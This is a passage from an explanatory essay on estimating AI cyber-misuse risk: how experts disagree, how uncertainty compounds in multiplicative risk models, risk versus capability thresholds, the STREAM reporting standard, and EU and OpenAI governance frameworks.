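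The groups disagreed about what competition problems show. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for this work. Testing the model on more competition problems wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the experts already knew which problems the imagined model could solve. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be which measurements matter, and recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

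AISI's range answers part of Group B's objection because it requires a model to connect dozens of steps over a long operation. Group B could still object that the range has no defenders and that AISI's staff, who set up the test, know more about using models than a typical criminal group does.

The agreement within each group is weak evidence that its members were right, because their answers, like those of model copies that exchange messages, aren't independent. The members had heard one another's arguments, and one member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion of the fourth problem. Some experts also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty.

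Many of the experts' questions were about conditions, such as how good the company's defences were, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve a problem every time or only once. Two people who assume different conditions are estimating different probabilities, even if they were asked the same question.

A larger project could give people more time and clearer questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same kind of procedure for whole risk models. Experts make individual estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They give a confidence interval as well as a best guess, and they work over a longer period instead of in one meeting. But these models often contain tens of quantities, and each needs an estimate at five levels of AI capability, so a model with 30 quantities needs 150 estimates.

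### How uncertainty multiplies

Even fairly good estimates can produce a very uncertain total, because a risk model multiplies them. In an invented example, the expected damage per year is

$$D=N\times a\times p\times d$$

where $N$ is the number of criminal groups with access to a model, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ is the average damage from a success. Suppose that each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two:

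| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $0.6 million | $10 million | $160 million |

The highest total is 256 times the lowest. It's unlikely that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, however. If the errors are independent, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor $f$ of the truth, the product of $k$ such estimates has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of

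$$F=f^{\sqrt{k}}$$

This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With four links and a factor of two at each, $F$ is 4, so the damage is probably between $2.5 million and $40 million. With six links, $F$ is about 5.5. The errors may not be independent, though. An expert who overestimates criminals' skills will probably overestimate both how often they try and how often they succeed, which makes the range wider.

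The average damage from a successful attack is especially hard to estimate if a few attacks cause most of the damage. An average of $1 million could mean that 99 attacks in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs about $90 million. With ten successful attacks a year, about nine years in ten would have no large one, and the damage in each of those years would be $1 million, compared with a long-run average of $10 million a year. An estimate based on a few recent years would therefore probably be far too low.

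The relative effect of AI can be much easier to estimate than the total. If a model changes only the chance of success, from 5% to 10%, it doubles the expected damage, whatever the other three numbers are. The split between the experts in Murray and colleagues' study also looks less extreme when their estimates are expressed as ratios. For the hardest problem, the model multiplies the chance of success by about 1.5 according to Group B's estimate and by about 3 according to Group A's. But if the model also attracts new criminals, the change in the chance of success is no longer enough to estimate the relative effect. A ratio is also not enough to judge whether the result is acceptable, because doubling a tiny risk may matter less than adding 1% to a huge one.

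### Limits on acceptable risk

Some industries set limits on the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants in Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

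A similar *risk threshold* for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people ultimately care about. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate the risk first and then decide that it is acceptable. A risk threshold would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently across different dangers. It also doesn't commit them to a particular safety measure, so they could replace one that worked badly.

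The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough. Suppose a regulator in the invented example limits expected damage to $20 million a year. The best guess of $10 million is within the limit, but given the uncertainty above, there is about a one in five chance that the true figure exceeds it. The regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to the best guess or to the top of the range, which is over the limit.

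Risk thresholds can also tempt developers to produce low estimates. If a company reduced each of the six numbers in Murray and colleagues' model by 20%, the resulting estimate would fall by 74%. An outside reviewer would have trouble objecting to any single change, because each would be well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

Aviation's limit is also hard to verify directly. Under the formula used for fatal crashes of driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead estimate the rate from the failure rates of parts, many of which they can test thousands of times. For AI misuse, the corresponding inputs include how many criminals will try and how good their victims' defences are, and these can change within months.

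Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to work out which safety measures are adequate. If risk estimates improve, companies could give them more weight. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that decision means weighing possible harms against benefits and the cost of precautions.

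This compromise seems better than using capability thresholds alone. A company that requires its strongest safeguards only for models that can attack hardened systems has already made a judgement about risk, namely that models that can attack only weakly defended systems need less protection. AISI's result shows why the company should justify that judgement. If many small companies have weak defences, a model far below OpenAI's Critical level could still do a lot of damage in total. With a rough risk model, the company could at least estimate how many weakly defended companies, attackers and successful attempts that much damage would require.

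Companies have so far made only loose commitments. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The agreement let them define the thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk or other factors. Koessler and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that companies didn't appear to have clear limits on how likely or severe a harm they would accept.

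### What developers have to report

Better reporting would let outsiders check how a company gets from a score to a decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the voluntary standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, asks developers to report who took part in a human baseline, how the people's test differed from the model's, and how they got people to do their best. It also asks for the number of model runs and a measure of uncertainty in the model's results.

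Other items concern the step from results to risk. A report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, and which results would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability. It should connect its conclusions about capability or risk to the evidence, and state what would prove them wrong and whether the developer registered this in advance. It should also describe notable disagreements about how to interpret the results, and say how much time was available for interpretation before release. A report on Murray and colleagues' workshop would have to mention the two groups and the 15 minutes per problem to satisfy these last two items.

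STREAM's checklist doesn't include a numerical probability of harm. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have used a poor test. STREAM allows companies to leave out details that would help an attacker if an independent body sees them and the report includes a statement from that body. It also says that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. AISI's account of the 32-step range already gives several of the items on the checklist, such as the number of attempts and how the range is easier than a real network, but the only human comparison it gives is the estimated 20 hours.

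Tests of dangerous capabilities are also a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to STREAM. The AI Act requires measures against systemic risks to be proportionate and to take the risks' "severity and probability" into account. Koessler and colleagues suggest risk thresholds as one way to meet this requirement. Unlike the British nuclear rules, the wording they quote doesn't set an acceptable probability.

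OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so the company's own decisions continue to depend mainly on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.
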